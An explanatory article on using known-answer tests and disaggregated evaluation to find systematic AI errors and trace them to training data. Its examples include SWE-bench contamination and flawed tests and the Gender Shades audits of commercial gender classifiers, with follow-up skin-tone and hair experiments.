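# Finding systematic errors in AI systems with known-answer tests and tracing them to training data

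## How a test with known answers finds a systematic error

In a known-answer test, an evaluator runs an AI system on cases whose correct answers people have already settled and compares each output with the correct answer. Programmers test ordinary software in much the same way, but they can usually trace a wrong output to a line of code, because somebody wrote the rules the software follows. Most current AI systems have no such line because their behaviour comes from machine learning, in which a training program adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit a large collection of examples, the training data. If the system keeps failing on one kind of case, the reason may lie in those examples, and changing them may remove the failure.

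An invented example will serve for the whole procedure. A fruit packer uses a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to spot rotten apples in photographs. The training data are photographs of apples, each with a label, "rotten" or "sound". To find out where the classifier goes wrong and why, the packer takes four steps:

1. Test the classifier on new photographs with expected answers, and mark every output right or wrong. An expected answer, which researchers also call the ground truth, is the output that people have fixed in advance as correct for a case.
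2. Look for a pattern in the errors. A systematic error recurs on one kind of case more often than chance explains.
3. Trace the error, which means gathering evidence about which property of the training data caused it.
4. Change the data by adding, removing, reweighting or relabelling examples, then train again and repeat the test on fresh cases.

Somebody has to decide the expected answers. The packer can cut each apple open, but few fields have a check that good. Often the expected answer is the majority opinion of several people who judged the same case. For computer code, it is usually a set of automatic checks that a correct program should pass.

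### Splitting the score by subgroup

A single overall score can hide systematic errors in less common cases because common cases dominate it. The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines as assessing and reporting performance separately for different groups of people. The same method works for any subgroup, meaning any set of test cases that share an attribute or combination of attributes.

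Suppose the packer tests 1,000 apples, of which 900 are red (group A) and 100 are green (group B).

| | Cases | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 18 | 2% | 1.3% to 3.1% |
| Group B | 100 | 20 | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| All | 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% | 2.8% to 5.2% |

The classifier's overall error rate is only 3.8%, but it fails on green apples ten times as often as on red ones. Green apples make up a tenth of the cases and more than half of the errors. Error rates can also be higher for a combination of attributes than for each attribute alone. Gender Shades, a 2018 study of commercial gender classifiers, found higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women overall or for darker-skinned people overall.

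The last column of the table is there because 100 apples are only a sample. Another 100 green apples would probably give a slightly different rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express that uncertainty. For an observed error rate p in n cases, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Over many repeated tests, intervals of this kind contain the true rate about 95% of the time. With 20 errors in 100 cases the interval runs from about 13% to 29%, far above the interval for red apples, so the gap is very unlikely to be an accident of sampling.

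Now suppose the test had held only ten green apples and the classifier had misjudged two. The observed rate is still 20%, but the interval runs from about 6% to 51%. The classifier might be somewhat worse on green apples, or it might be close to useless. Small subgroups can also be falsely reassuring, because even with no errors in ten cases, the upper end of the interval is about 28%. A test set with equal numbers from each group narrows the interval for rare groups, but its overall score no longer matches the population. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, so ten photographs of one apple do not count as ten cases.

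Searching through many subgroups brings a different problem, false alarms. Suppose the packer sorts the apples by variety, orchard, size and so on into twenty separate subgroups, and the classifier really performs equally well on all of them. If each statistical test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the probability of flagging at least one subgroup is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A stricter threshold helps, such as 5% divided by the number of subgroups, which gives 0.25% for each. Better still, the packer can treat the flagged subgroup as a guess and test it on new apples.

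Barocas and colleagues similarly distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible gaps, from confirmatory ones, which state a hypothesis beforehand and control for other influences on performance. They say most of the well-known disaggregated evaluations are exploratory because confirmatory ones are so hard to design.

### Kinds of error and other influences

The packer's 20 errors on green apples could be false positives or false negatives. A false positive is a sound apple that the classifier marks as rotten, which wastes fruit. A false negative is a rotten apple that it passes, which then reaches a customer. Barocas and colleagues point out that with face recognition at an office door, a false positive lets a stranger in and harms the employer, while a false negative shuts an employee out. An evaluator who reports only one of the two rates will miss any gap between groups in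 the other. It also matters whether the evaluator reports the gap as a difference or a ratio, because false negative rates of 1% and 10% differ by just nine percentage points, but people in the second group meet the error ten times as often.

Some common measures can show a gap between groups even when the model treats them identically. Precision, the share of flagged cases that really are positive, is one of these, because it depends on how common positives are in the test set. Say the classifier catches 90% of rotten apples and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, whatever their colour. If half the red apples in the test are rotten but only 5% of the green ones are, precision is about 95% for red apples and about 49% for green. *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (Hall, Chern and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends comparing true positive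 and false positive rates, or giving every group the same mix of positives and negatives. In its case studies of object recognition, such choices changed the size of the measured gaps and sometimes reversed which group a model appeared to serve better.

Then there are differences between the groups other than the one of interest. Perhaps all the green apples came from a dim warehouse, which would make red against green a confounded comparison. Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to deal with such factors:

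- The evaluator can draw test cases from real use, so that any gap is at least one that users meet, though its cause stays unclear.
- The evaluator can hold the other factor constant, for instance by using only well-lit photographs. This isolates colour but can conceal a problem, since poor light hurts face detection more for people with darker skin.
- The evaluator can cover a range of lighting conditions within each group and report the combinations. This gives the most conclusive evidence and needs the most data.

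### From the pattern to the training data

Three faults in training data often turn up as causes of systematic errors. The simplest is too few examples of one kind of case. If 98% of the training photographs show red apples, fitting the green ones well does little to reduce the overall training error, and the model may never learn what rot looks like on green skin.

Labels can also cause systematic errors. An employee might mistake the natural brown patches on some green apples for rot. Or the packer might avoid cutting apples open by labelling as rotten every apple that a customer sent back. This is a proxy label, which stands in for the quantity people care about, and it is wrong whenever a customer returns a sound apple for looking ugly. Even an accurate label can mean different things in different groups. In Visual Genome, a large collection of annotated photographs, Hall and colleagues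 found that "base" often meant a baseball base in images of men and the bottom of an object in images of women.

A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data but is not a sound basis for the answer. If most photographs of rotten apples came from one warehouse with blue crates, the model can score well in training by responding to the crates. It will then fail on rotten apples in brown crates.

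These faults need different repairs, so the packer should not skip from step two to step four. Adding green apples would help if there were too few, but if the labels on green apples are wrong, adding more with the same wrong labels could make the error worse. Fixing the crate problem requires adding sound apples in blue crates and rotten ones in brown. The cause may also lie outside the data, for instance in a camera that records green skin poorly.

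Evidence for the cause of an error varies in strength. The weakest kind is a match between the error and the makeup of the training data. For example, a classifier does badly on green apples, and green apples are scarce in its training data. It is reasonable to suspect the shortage, but green apples may also differ from red ones in other ways, or may simply be harder to classify.

A counterfactual test is stronger. The evaluator changes one feature of an input, holds the rest fixed and sees whether the output changes. If digitally recolouring a red apple green flips the answer from "rotten" to "sound", colour affects the output, provided the editing changed nothing else in the picture. A controlled comparison can similarly narrow down the possible causes of an error. When researchers had Black and white speakers say the same words to commercial speech recognition systems, the systems made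 more errors for Black speakers. Because the words were the same, the difference pointed to the part of the system that models sound rather than the part that models word sequences. Barocas and colleagues use this case to show how outsiders can infer where in a system a fault lies. Such tests show what the model responds to, but not how training made it respond that way.

The strongest evidence that training data causes an error comes from a retraining experiment. The researcher trains models that differ only in their data, say with 2%, 10% and 50% green apples in a training set of constant size, and gives them all the same test. Training involves random choices, so each version needs several runs. If the error on green apples falls steadily as their share rises, the share affects the error, at least for this kind of model. Fixing the error by adding green apples is somewhat weaker evidence,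 because the extra apples might compensate for a bad camera even if a shortage had not caused the error. The largest language models are so expensive to train that researchers seldom train one twice just to compare data. They often have to use smaller models and argue that the result carries over.

### Why test cases must stay out of training

The packer might add the photographs of the 20 misjudged green apples to the training data. The score on the same 1,000 apples would then rise even if the classifier had not improved on green apples in general, because a model can memorise individual answers. Researchers call this overlap between training and test data contamination. To learn whether a repair worked, the packer needs to train on new green apples and test on different new ones.

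Contamination can happen unintentionally with language models, because their training data include much of the public internet. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability with 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and has to write a fix. Automatic checks from the original project, which the model does not see, determine whether the fix is correct. Because the projects are public, the human fixes are public too. Brand and Denain reviewed the test for the research group Epoch AI and rated its contamination risk as high.

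*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published by OpenAI in February 2026, reported that every leading model the company had probed could reproduce the human-written fix, or exact wording from the problem, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced details of the fix down to line numbers. OpenAI had first noticed the problem in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter named "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that the parameter was added in about version 4.1 of the software. A pass on such a task reflects exposure to it in training more than skill. OpenAI recommends writing test cases privately, putting published ones behind passwords, and marking them with canary strings, which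 are unique pieces of text that let developers filter the cases out of training data.

### When the expected answer is wrong

Contamination makes a model look better than it is, but faulty expected answers usually make it look worse and can be mistaken for a systematic error in the model. Barocas and colleagues warn that if the ground truth is wrong in unknown ways, the results of a disaggregated evaluation are meaningless, however carefully it was designed.

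Such faults are hard to keep out. SWE-bench Verified has them even though OpenAI created it in 2024 to remove bad problems from an older test. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, 93 software developers took part in the review, with three people checking each problem, and Epoch AI later put the remaining error rate at 5–10%. The 2026 audit found more errors. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the checks required an implementation detail that a correct fix need not share. For example, one set of checks imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the problem description, so a working fix with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the checks tested for features that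 the description had not requested.

The 59.4% covers only the 138 problems that a model often failed, where bad checks would be more common, so it is not the error rate of the whole test. But it amounts to about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 were flawed even if the other 362 were perfect. That is well above the earlier estimate. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed".

Problems of this sort show up in the scores as a subgroup with a high error rate. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured the effect on another programming test, SWE-Milestone. Parts of the test that depended on an unstated name failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable parts. When Ding withheld a single hidden name from the reference solutions, which are correct by definition, the checks failed to compile in 126 of 128 cases. An evaluator who saw only the failure rates might look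 in the training data for a weakness that the answer key had created.

Expected answers can also be too lenient. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review fixes that had passed the automatic checks, and the maintainers would not have accepted many of them into the project. Moving to a newer test did not solve the problem. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. Some checks were too strict, and others let incomplete fixes through. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a task that asked for one space where the hidden check expected two.

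Before suspecting the training data, the packer can cut open a few of the green apples that the classifier supposedly got wrong.

### A weakness in vision that nobody has traced

Programming tests need experts to settle the answers, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, all at Google, had four people attempt the original version of each question without tools, and kept it only if at least three succeeded. That left 251 questions, each with its variants. An audit then removed 115 of these groups for ambiguity, wrong expected answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. The final test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants.

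The five best models answer 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The stricter measure counts a family as correct only if a model answers all four variants correctly on four attempts each, 16 answers in all, and the same five models average 85.8% on it. On this measure, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 97.5% in mathematical and algorithmic families but 69.9% in visual ones, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 83.3% and 62.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, scores 98.3% and 90.2%, but the intervals overlap, so its gap is less certain. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions (84%) and worst on the mathematical ones (76%) in the full pool of candidate questions.

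Kelly and colleagues also had an AI model sort the wrong answers by cause. It attributed 73% of them to visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A second model attributed 72% to the same cause. These shares have to be compared with the 58% of questions that include an image, so the category scores are stronger evidence. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had failed, so the test locates weaknesses but gives little indication of how often they occur in everyday use. Still, 16 of the 18 models evaluated were released after the questions were finished, and the weakness is present in these new models.

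The errors also look systematic because they recur across models. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused almost no trouble. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, gives similar evidence on a larger scale. On tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a third test, the remaining difficulties were spread over several kinds of perception, including reading text and tracking objects, so "vision" may well be more than one weakness.

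All this concerns the first two steps, but one further result from Kelly and colleagues bears on the third. When they cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical families and by 3.1 on visual ones. Longer reasoning apparently does little to help a model that has misread an image, which suggests that the error arises early, when the model processes the image. It is not known why the model misreads images. Training images may seldom come with exact counts, captions may rarely give the positions of objects, or the image encoder may discard fine detail. Only the first two would be faults in the data. Kelly and colleagues did not run a retraining experiment that could distinguish between these explanations.

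## The 2018 test of commercial gender classifiers and the vendors' response

A gender classifier takes a photograph of a face and returns the label "male" or "female". In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose service is called Face++, each sold one as part of a larger face-analysis product that customers' programs used over the internet. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested the three classifiers on photographs with known answers and found that all three failed most often on darker-skinned women. The vendors replaced all three within months, so those error rates no longer apply to the vendors' products. The case is still instructive because the evidence for the error is much stronger than the evidence for its cause.

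Joy Buolamwini came across the problem by accident as a graduate student at MIT. According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, she was building an art installation that followed people's head movements with a commercial face-analysis program. The program worked so unreliably on darker-skinned users that the team had a lighter-skinned member demonstrate it. She then sent photographs of herself to several commercial programs. Some found no face, and the rest consistently got her gender wrong. But one person's photographs cannot establish a systematic error, and the standard test sets of the time were little help in establishing one.

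### Why existing benchmarks hid the problem

Standard benchmarks contained few people from the groups on which the classifiers failed. One influential benchmark of celebrity faces, Labeled Faces in the Wild, was about 77.5% male and 83.5% White. Researchers had reported 97.35% accuracy on it for a face recognition system without breaking the figure down by race or gender.

Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the skin types of the people in two newer benchmarks. In IJB-A, which a US government agency released in 2015 and which was meant to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the 500 people had lighter skin. In Adience, a benchmark for gender classification, 86.2% of the 2,194 people they could label had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, or 22 people, and 7.4% of Adience.

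A mix like IJB-A's can hide much of a classifier's error. Microsoft's classifier had an overall error rate of 6.3% on the more balanced test that Buolamwini and Gebru later built. If that test had used IJB-A's proportions, with the same error rate in each group, the overall rate would have been about 2.2%.

The way researchers collected faces could make the shortage worse. Many large collections began with a program that searched photographs for faces. If the program overlooked darker faces, those faces never entered the benchmark, so testing on it could not reveal that later systems failed on them.

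### The parliamentarians and their labels

The new test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, consists of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They are public figures, and government websites publish their photographs under permissive licences. To get enough women, Buolamwini and Gebru picked countries from a ranking of parliaments by gender parity. Rwanda's parliament had the highest share of women in the world, and several Nordic countries were in the top ten. Senegal and South Africa were the next-highest African countries. The final set has 437 people from South Africa, 349 from Sweden, 197 from Finland, 149 from Senegal, 75 from Rwanda and 63 from Iceland. Women make up 44.6% of the set and darker-skinned people 46.4%. About 270 people are darker-skinned women.

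Buolamwini and Gebru chose countries from opposite ends of the range of skin colour to make the two groups more distinct. As a result, about 97% of the darker-skinned people in the benchmark belong to African parliaments and 87% of the lighter-skinned people to European ones. The drawback is that a comparison by skin type is almost a comparison by continent, with different photographers and cameras.

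The researchers classified skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six steps based on how skin reacts to sun and is coarse for darker skin. Three people, including both researchers, labelled the portraits, and a surgical dermatologist supplied the definitive skin types. Because skin type judged from a photograph can easily be a step off, the researchers grouped types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker.

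The gender labels came from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance, so the expected answer is the gender that other people perceive, which is not always the person's own. The vendors did not document whether their labels meant gender identity or biological sex, and a choice of two labels leaves some people out.

### The error rates

Buolamwini and Gebru ran the test in April and May 2017. The table gives the percentage of each group that each classifier mislabelled.

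| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The published figures are consistent with each other only if these rates are the share of people mislabelled. The paper instead defines them as one minus precision, which would make them depend on the mix of men and women in each group. That definition appears to be a mistake, so the comparison is still valid.

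Chance cannot explain gaps this large. The test included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the 95% interval for Microsoft's 20.8% error rate on them runs from roughly 16% to 26%. Microsoft's classifier made no errors on the 385 or so lighter-skinned men, which gives an interval from 0% to about 1%. Darker-skinned women were a fifth of the test but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the classifier. Results were even worse for women with the darkest skin, type VI. MIT News reported that two of the systems mislabelled 46.5% and 46.8% of them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

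The Face++ results show most clearly why evaluators should test combinations of attributes. Face++ mislabelled 0.7% of darker-skinned men and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, so an evaluator who tested it only on men would have concluded that skin type made no difference.

### Did the photographs cause the gap?

The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. That could have produced the gap even if the classifiers handled darker faces as well as lighter ones. To test this, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were the most consistent in pose and lighting and covered the widest range of skin types.

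The gap remained in the South African subset. Microsoft's classifier mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Face++ mislabelled 36.0% of the darker-skinned women, 0.5% of the darker-skinned men and no lighter-skinned people. IBM's classifier mislabelled 33.1% of the darker-skinned women, 5.7% of the darker-skinned men, 1.6% of the lighter-skinned men and no lighter-skinned women. The subset has only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so even with no errors, the confidence interval for their error rate reaches 12%. That is still below the interval for darker-skinned women on Microsoft's classifier, which starts at about 18%.

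This is good evidence for Buolamwini and Gebru's conclusion that differences between the countries' photographs do not fully explain the errors. The camera may still contribute, however. Default camera settings often expose lighter skin better, so even one photographer using one camera may take worse pictures of darker-skinned members. Microsoft's perfect score on the darker-skinned South African men seems to be only weak evidence against that explanation, because a classifier that tends to label hard-to-classify faces "male" would still label those men correctly while misclassifying the women.

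### What the audit could not show

The vendors did not describe their training data in their documentation, and outsiders could only submit photographs and read the labels. Any claim that darker-skinned women were scarce in the training data was therefore an inference.

The guess was reasonable because the public face datasets had the same shortage. In written testimony for *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, a US Congress hearing, Buolamwini (2019) listed seven prominent datasets in which the share of darker-skinned people ranged from 5.4% to 35.6%. She added that private companies might have different collections and that outsiders could not know unless the companies disclosed them. The match between the errors and the training data was therefore also a guess, and would have been weak evidence even if confirmed.

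*Gender Shades* also notes that skin tone itself may not have caused the errors, because darker skin may go together with facial shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training data.

### The repairs and the second audit

The researchers sent the three companies a version of the paper that didn't name them on 19 December 2017, then published it with their names in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its classifier 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

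Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News that IBM had changed both the data and the underlying neural network. The new model had half a million images "with balanced types." The work had taken eight or nine months, and he said it was not specifically a response to the paper.

In June 2018, Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training and benchmark data, started collecting new data focused on skin tone, gender and age, and improved its classifier to give more precise results. The company said error rates had fallen by up to 20 times for darker-skinned men and women and by nine times for women overall.

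In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark in August 2018. They added Amazon, whose Rekognition service had police customers, and Kairos, a small face recognition company. The table gives the percentage of darker-skinned women that each classifier mislabelled, and the gap in percentage points between the error rates for its worst and best subgroups.

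| | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | not tested | 31.4 |

Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell to about a fourteenth of its old value, while IBM's only halved. Error on lighter-skinned men stayed the same or fell slightly, and overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so no vendor had to trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on another. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate of any group for every vendor.

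Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men, and their overall error rates were 8.66% and 6.60%. Their results were similar to those of the first three vendors the year before. This suggests that being named in public pushed the first three to act, but Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, so they could not tell how fast the two had been improving without such pressure.

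### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the findings in January 2019, the day after they appeared. Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, called the study misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

Wood complained that the study used gender labels to judge facial recognition. Facial analysis describes a face, for instance as smiling or bearded, whereas facial recognition matches one face against others, and Amazon used different technology and training data for the two. *Note to Press* (2019), from the US technology-policy think tank ITIF, drew the same distinction for journalists. Wood and ITIF were right that errors in gender labels do not measure errors in matching, but the study's error rates were for gender labels, so the distinction does not lower them. Buolamwini replied that every system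 that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias, and that police can use a gender label to narrow a search, according to a summary in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*.

Rekognition gives each result a confidence score, and Wood objected that the study did not report which threshold it had used. Amazon recommended 99% when police use facial recognition. Buolamwini answered that a system can give a wrong result a high confidence score, and that users often keep the default settings. The sheriff's office of Washington County, a Rekognition customer, said that it did not set a threshold, though it later added that it used the results only as leads.

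On its own reconstruction of the benchmark, IBM reported that its classifier had an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, counting only labels with a confidence above 99%. The second audit counted every label and found an error rate of 16.97%. Both figures can be correct, because a threshold removes many of the doubtful cases. However, in the 2017 test, the classifier's confidence was lowest for darker-skinned women, so a strict threshold would probably have left more of them than of other groups without a label. A fair report that uses a threshold therefore needs to include both the error rate and the share of people who got no label, for each group. The second audit also omitted some people, though to a lesser extent, because it left out faces that a service failed to detect.

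Wood also said that the researchers had tested an outdated version, because Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018, three months after the test. Buolamwini asked how many customers had moved to the new one. Amazon then cited its own test of the latest version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. Amazon found no significant difference in the accuracy of gender classification. Buolamwini noted that outsiders could not assess that result without details of the images. Amazon had also grouped people by ethnicity, and those it counted as African American may have had much lighter skin than members of the Senegalese parliament.

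### What a repeated test can prove

The second audit used the same faces as the first. The researchers had not shared the benchmark with any company, but their paper contained enough detail to rebuild it from public websites, and IBM had rebuilt a version. A vendor could have fitted its classifier to those 1,270 people unintentionally by choosing whichever candidate model scored best on them. There is no evidence that any vendor did this, but only a test on new faces could rule it out.

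Raji, Gebru and colleagues ran such a test in October 2019 for *Saving Face* (2020). They tried Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company no earlier audit had covered, on photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four subgroups. For gender, the gap between the best and worst subgroups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.50 for Amazon and 19.10 for Clarifai. Microsoft's improvement therefore extended beyond the parliamentarians. Amazon's classifier now did well too, which fits Wood's claim that newer versions were better.

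However, testing on celebrities can make a classifier look more accurate than it is. Microsoft's celebrity-naming feature identified 98.69% of the faces, so the company's data probably included other photographs of the same people. Familiarity alone cannot explain the good gender scores, since Clarifai named 95% of the faces and still had the large gap.

The same test suggested that the improvement might be narrow. When the services estimated age, with errors of up to eight years counted as correct, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points, and both did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors examine. The contrast is consistent with this, but age is harder to estimate, every service did poorly on it, and the average age of the celebrities differed between subgroups, from 32 for lighter-skinned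 women to 41 for darker-skinned men.

Later evidence on Amazon is also less favourable. *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) ran Rekognition on a benchmark of faces sorted by ethnicity. The false positive rate for its gender labels was 0.07 for African women, 0.04 for Indian women, 0.02 for Asian women, and 0.00 for Caucasian women and for men in every group. The error rates were far lower than in 2018, but they were still highest for darker-skinned women.

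### Did the new data fix the error?

Microsoft's new classifier was plainly better, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the data, because the company changed the training data and the classifier together. The new benchmark data may also have helped by making failures visible during development. To separate the effects, Microsoft would have had to train the old classifier on the new data and the new classifier on the old data, then compare the error rates. It reported no such experiment. IBM also changed both its images and its network, so the same doubt applies to its results. In her testimony, Buolamwini warned against assuming that more inclusive training data alone would close the gaps, since the vendors that credited better data still did worst on darker-skinned women.

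Researchers outside the companies could at least hold the model constant while varying the training data. In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) trained the same type of neural network on several face datasets, including one they had collected with seven race groups in roughly equal numbers. They tested the models on photographs from sources that none of the datasets had used. When the model was trained on their dataset, its accuracy in classifying gender differed by less than one percentage point between men and women, and between White and non-White people. A model trained on a much smaller and mostly White dataset had a gap of 32 points between men and women.

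The balanced data did better even when the researchers cut them to 9,000 images, so size was not the whole explanation. This comparison is stronger evidence than the vendors' repairs that training data can produce such gaps. But the datasets also differed in where the photographs came from and how people had labelled them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance. It also does not show what was in Microsoft's or IBM's data in 2017.

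### What became of the products

Most of the vendors later restricted or withdrew the products. IBM removed facial recognition from its public service in September 2019 and left the market in June 2020, during the US protests over racial justice. Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall, which made further audits harder. Amazon announced in June 2020 that it would pause police use of Rekognition's facial recognition for at least a year, but Rekognition still returned gender labels when outside researchers tested it for the 2023 study.

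Microsoft stopped offering general-purpose gender classification. It announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that new customers would lose access to gender, age and emotion labels on 21 June 2022 and existing customers by 30 June 2023. Its stated reason was that customers could use such labels to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services, rather than any concern about accuracy. It kept the capability for some accessibility tools, such as Seeing AI, its app for people with disabilities. Raji and colleagues had made a related argument two years earlier, that gender classification can do harm even when the label is correct, so equal accuracy may be the wrong goal for it.

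The original photographs are no longer available either. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, explains in *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* that it has stopped providing the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark because European data protection law now covers many of the faces. It announced the release of the vendors' original responses from the 2018 paper instead. Researchers can use those to re-examine the old errors, but not to test a new classifier.

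## Experiments on why darker-skinned women were misclassified

*Gender Shades* did not establish which features of darker-skinned women's faces caused the classifiers' errors. Researchers tested the most obvious explanation, skin colour, with counterfactual tests on altered faces. The two main studies came from IBM and Amazon, which the audits had criticised, and both concluded that skin colour itself has little effect.

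### Lightening and darkening the photographs

*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) examined IBM's classifier. All ten authors worked at IBM Research, so they had a stake in the result, although they also published figures unflattering to IBM. They used the version on sale in August 2018, after IBM had replaced the one in *Gender Shades*, so their results concern the errors that remained after the replacement.

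The team collected 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments and sorted them into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups. The classifier mislabelled 17.5% of the darker-skinned women, 1.5% of the lighter-skinned women and less than 1% of the men in either group.

A digital photograph can record each pixel as one value for brightness, called luminance, and two for colour. In these portraits, skin differed between people almost entirely in luminance, so the researchers could change a person's skin tone by changing luminance alone. They did this in two ways. In a mode shift, they added a constant to the luminance of the skin pixels to move the most common value to a new one. In optimal transport, they gave the skin the whole spread of luminance values from another person's photograph while altering the original as little as possible. Optimal transport produced more realistic pictures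 but took up to a minute for each.

The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 means "male". The researchers compared each woman's original score with her average score across the altered versions.

| | Mode shift | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women labelled correctly only after lightening (of 212) | 5 | 9 |
| Darker-skinned women whose score moved by 0.1 or less | 86.6% | 76.6% |
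| Lighter-skinned women mislabelled only after darkening (of 296) | 0 | 2 |
| Lighter-skinned women whose score moved by 0.1 or less | 96.3% | 92.1% |

Only 33 to 37 of the 212 women were misclassified to begin with, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, so the five and nine corrections from lightening amount to roughly 15% and 25% of the errors. With optimal transport, the average score also moved slightly towards "female", by more than chance explains. Skin luminance therefore seems to have some effect. But even if lightening caused no new errors, the error rate for darker-skinned women would fall only to about 13%, compared with 1.5% for lighter-skinned women, so most of the gap must have another cause.

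That cause could still involve the camera. Lightening a photograph cannot restore detail that an underexposed picture never captured.

### Short hair

The researchers noticed that 29 of the 33 misclassified darker-skinned women had short hair. They then labelled the hair length of every woman in the set and compared the classifier's accuracy across hair lengths.

| | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
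|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy, long hair | 92% | 99.5% |
| Share with short hair | 72% | 46% |

Among both darker- and lighter-skinned women, those with short hair were misclassified more often, and more of the darker-skinned women had short hair. But darker-skinned women were also misclassified more often than lighter-skinned women with hair of the same length. If they had had long hair as often as lighter-skinned women, and their own error rate at each length had stayed the same, the gap in error rates between the two groups would have shrunk by a bit less than a third. This is a rough estimate, because the hair figures imply an error rate of about 5% for lighter-skinned women instead of the reported 1.5%.

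Because Muthukumar and colleagues could not edit hair convincingly, they cropped it out. IBM's service did not allow this, so they had to train new classifiers on 20,000 cropped photographs of celebrities. One classifier, which used facial features extracted by IBM's software, was right for 66.3% of darker-skinned women, 80.6% of lighter-skinned women and more than 90% of men. Another, which used features from a newer academic network, was more accurate overall but still had a gap of 15 to 20 percentage points between the two groups of women.

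The cropping experiment shows that a gap can arise without any information about hair, but a classifier that sees hair may still rely on it. The researchers' conclusion that hair length does not drive the errors is therefore too strong.

### Lips, eyes, cheeks and makeup

The team next looked for parts of the face that a classifier treats as sufficient evidence of gender. For each photograph, their method searches for a reduced image Δ that minimises

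c·f(Δ) + β‖Δ‖₁ + ‖Δ‖₂²

Here f(Δ) is low when the classifier gives Δ the same label as the full photograph by a clear margin. The other two terms grow as Δ keeps more of the picture, and c and β set the relative weights of the terms. The result is a small part of the face that would get the same label on its own.

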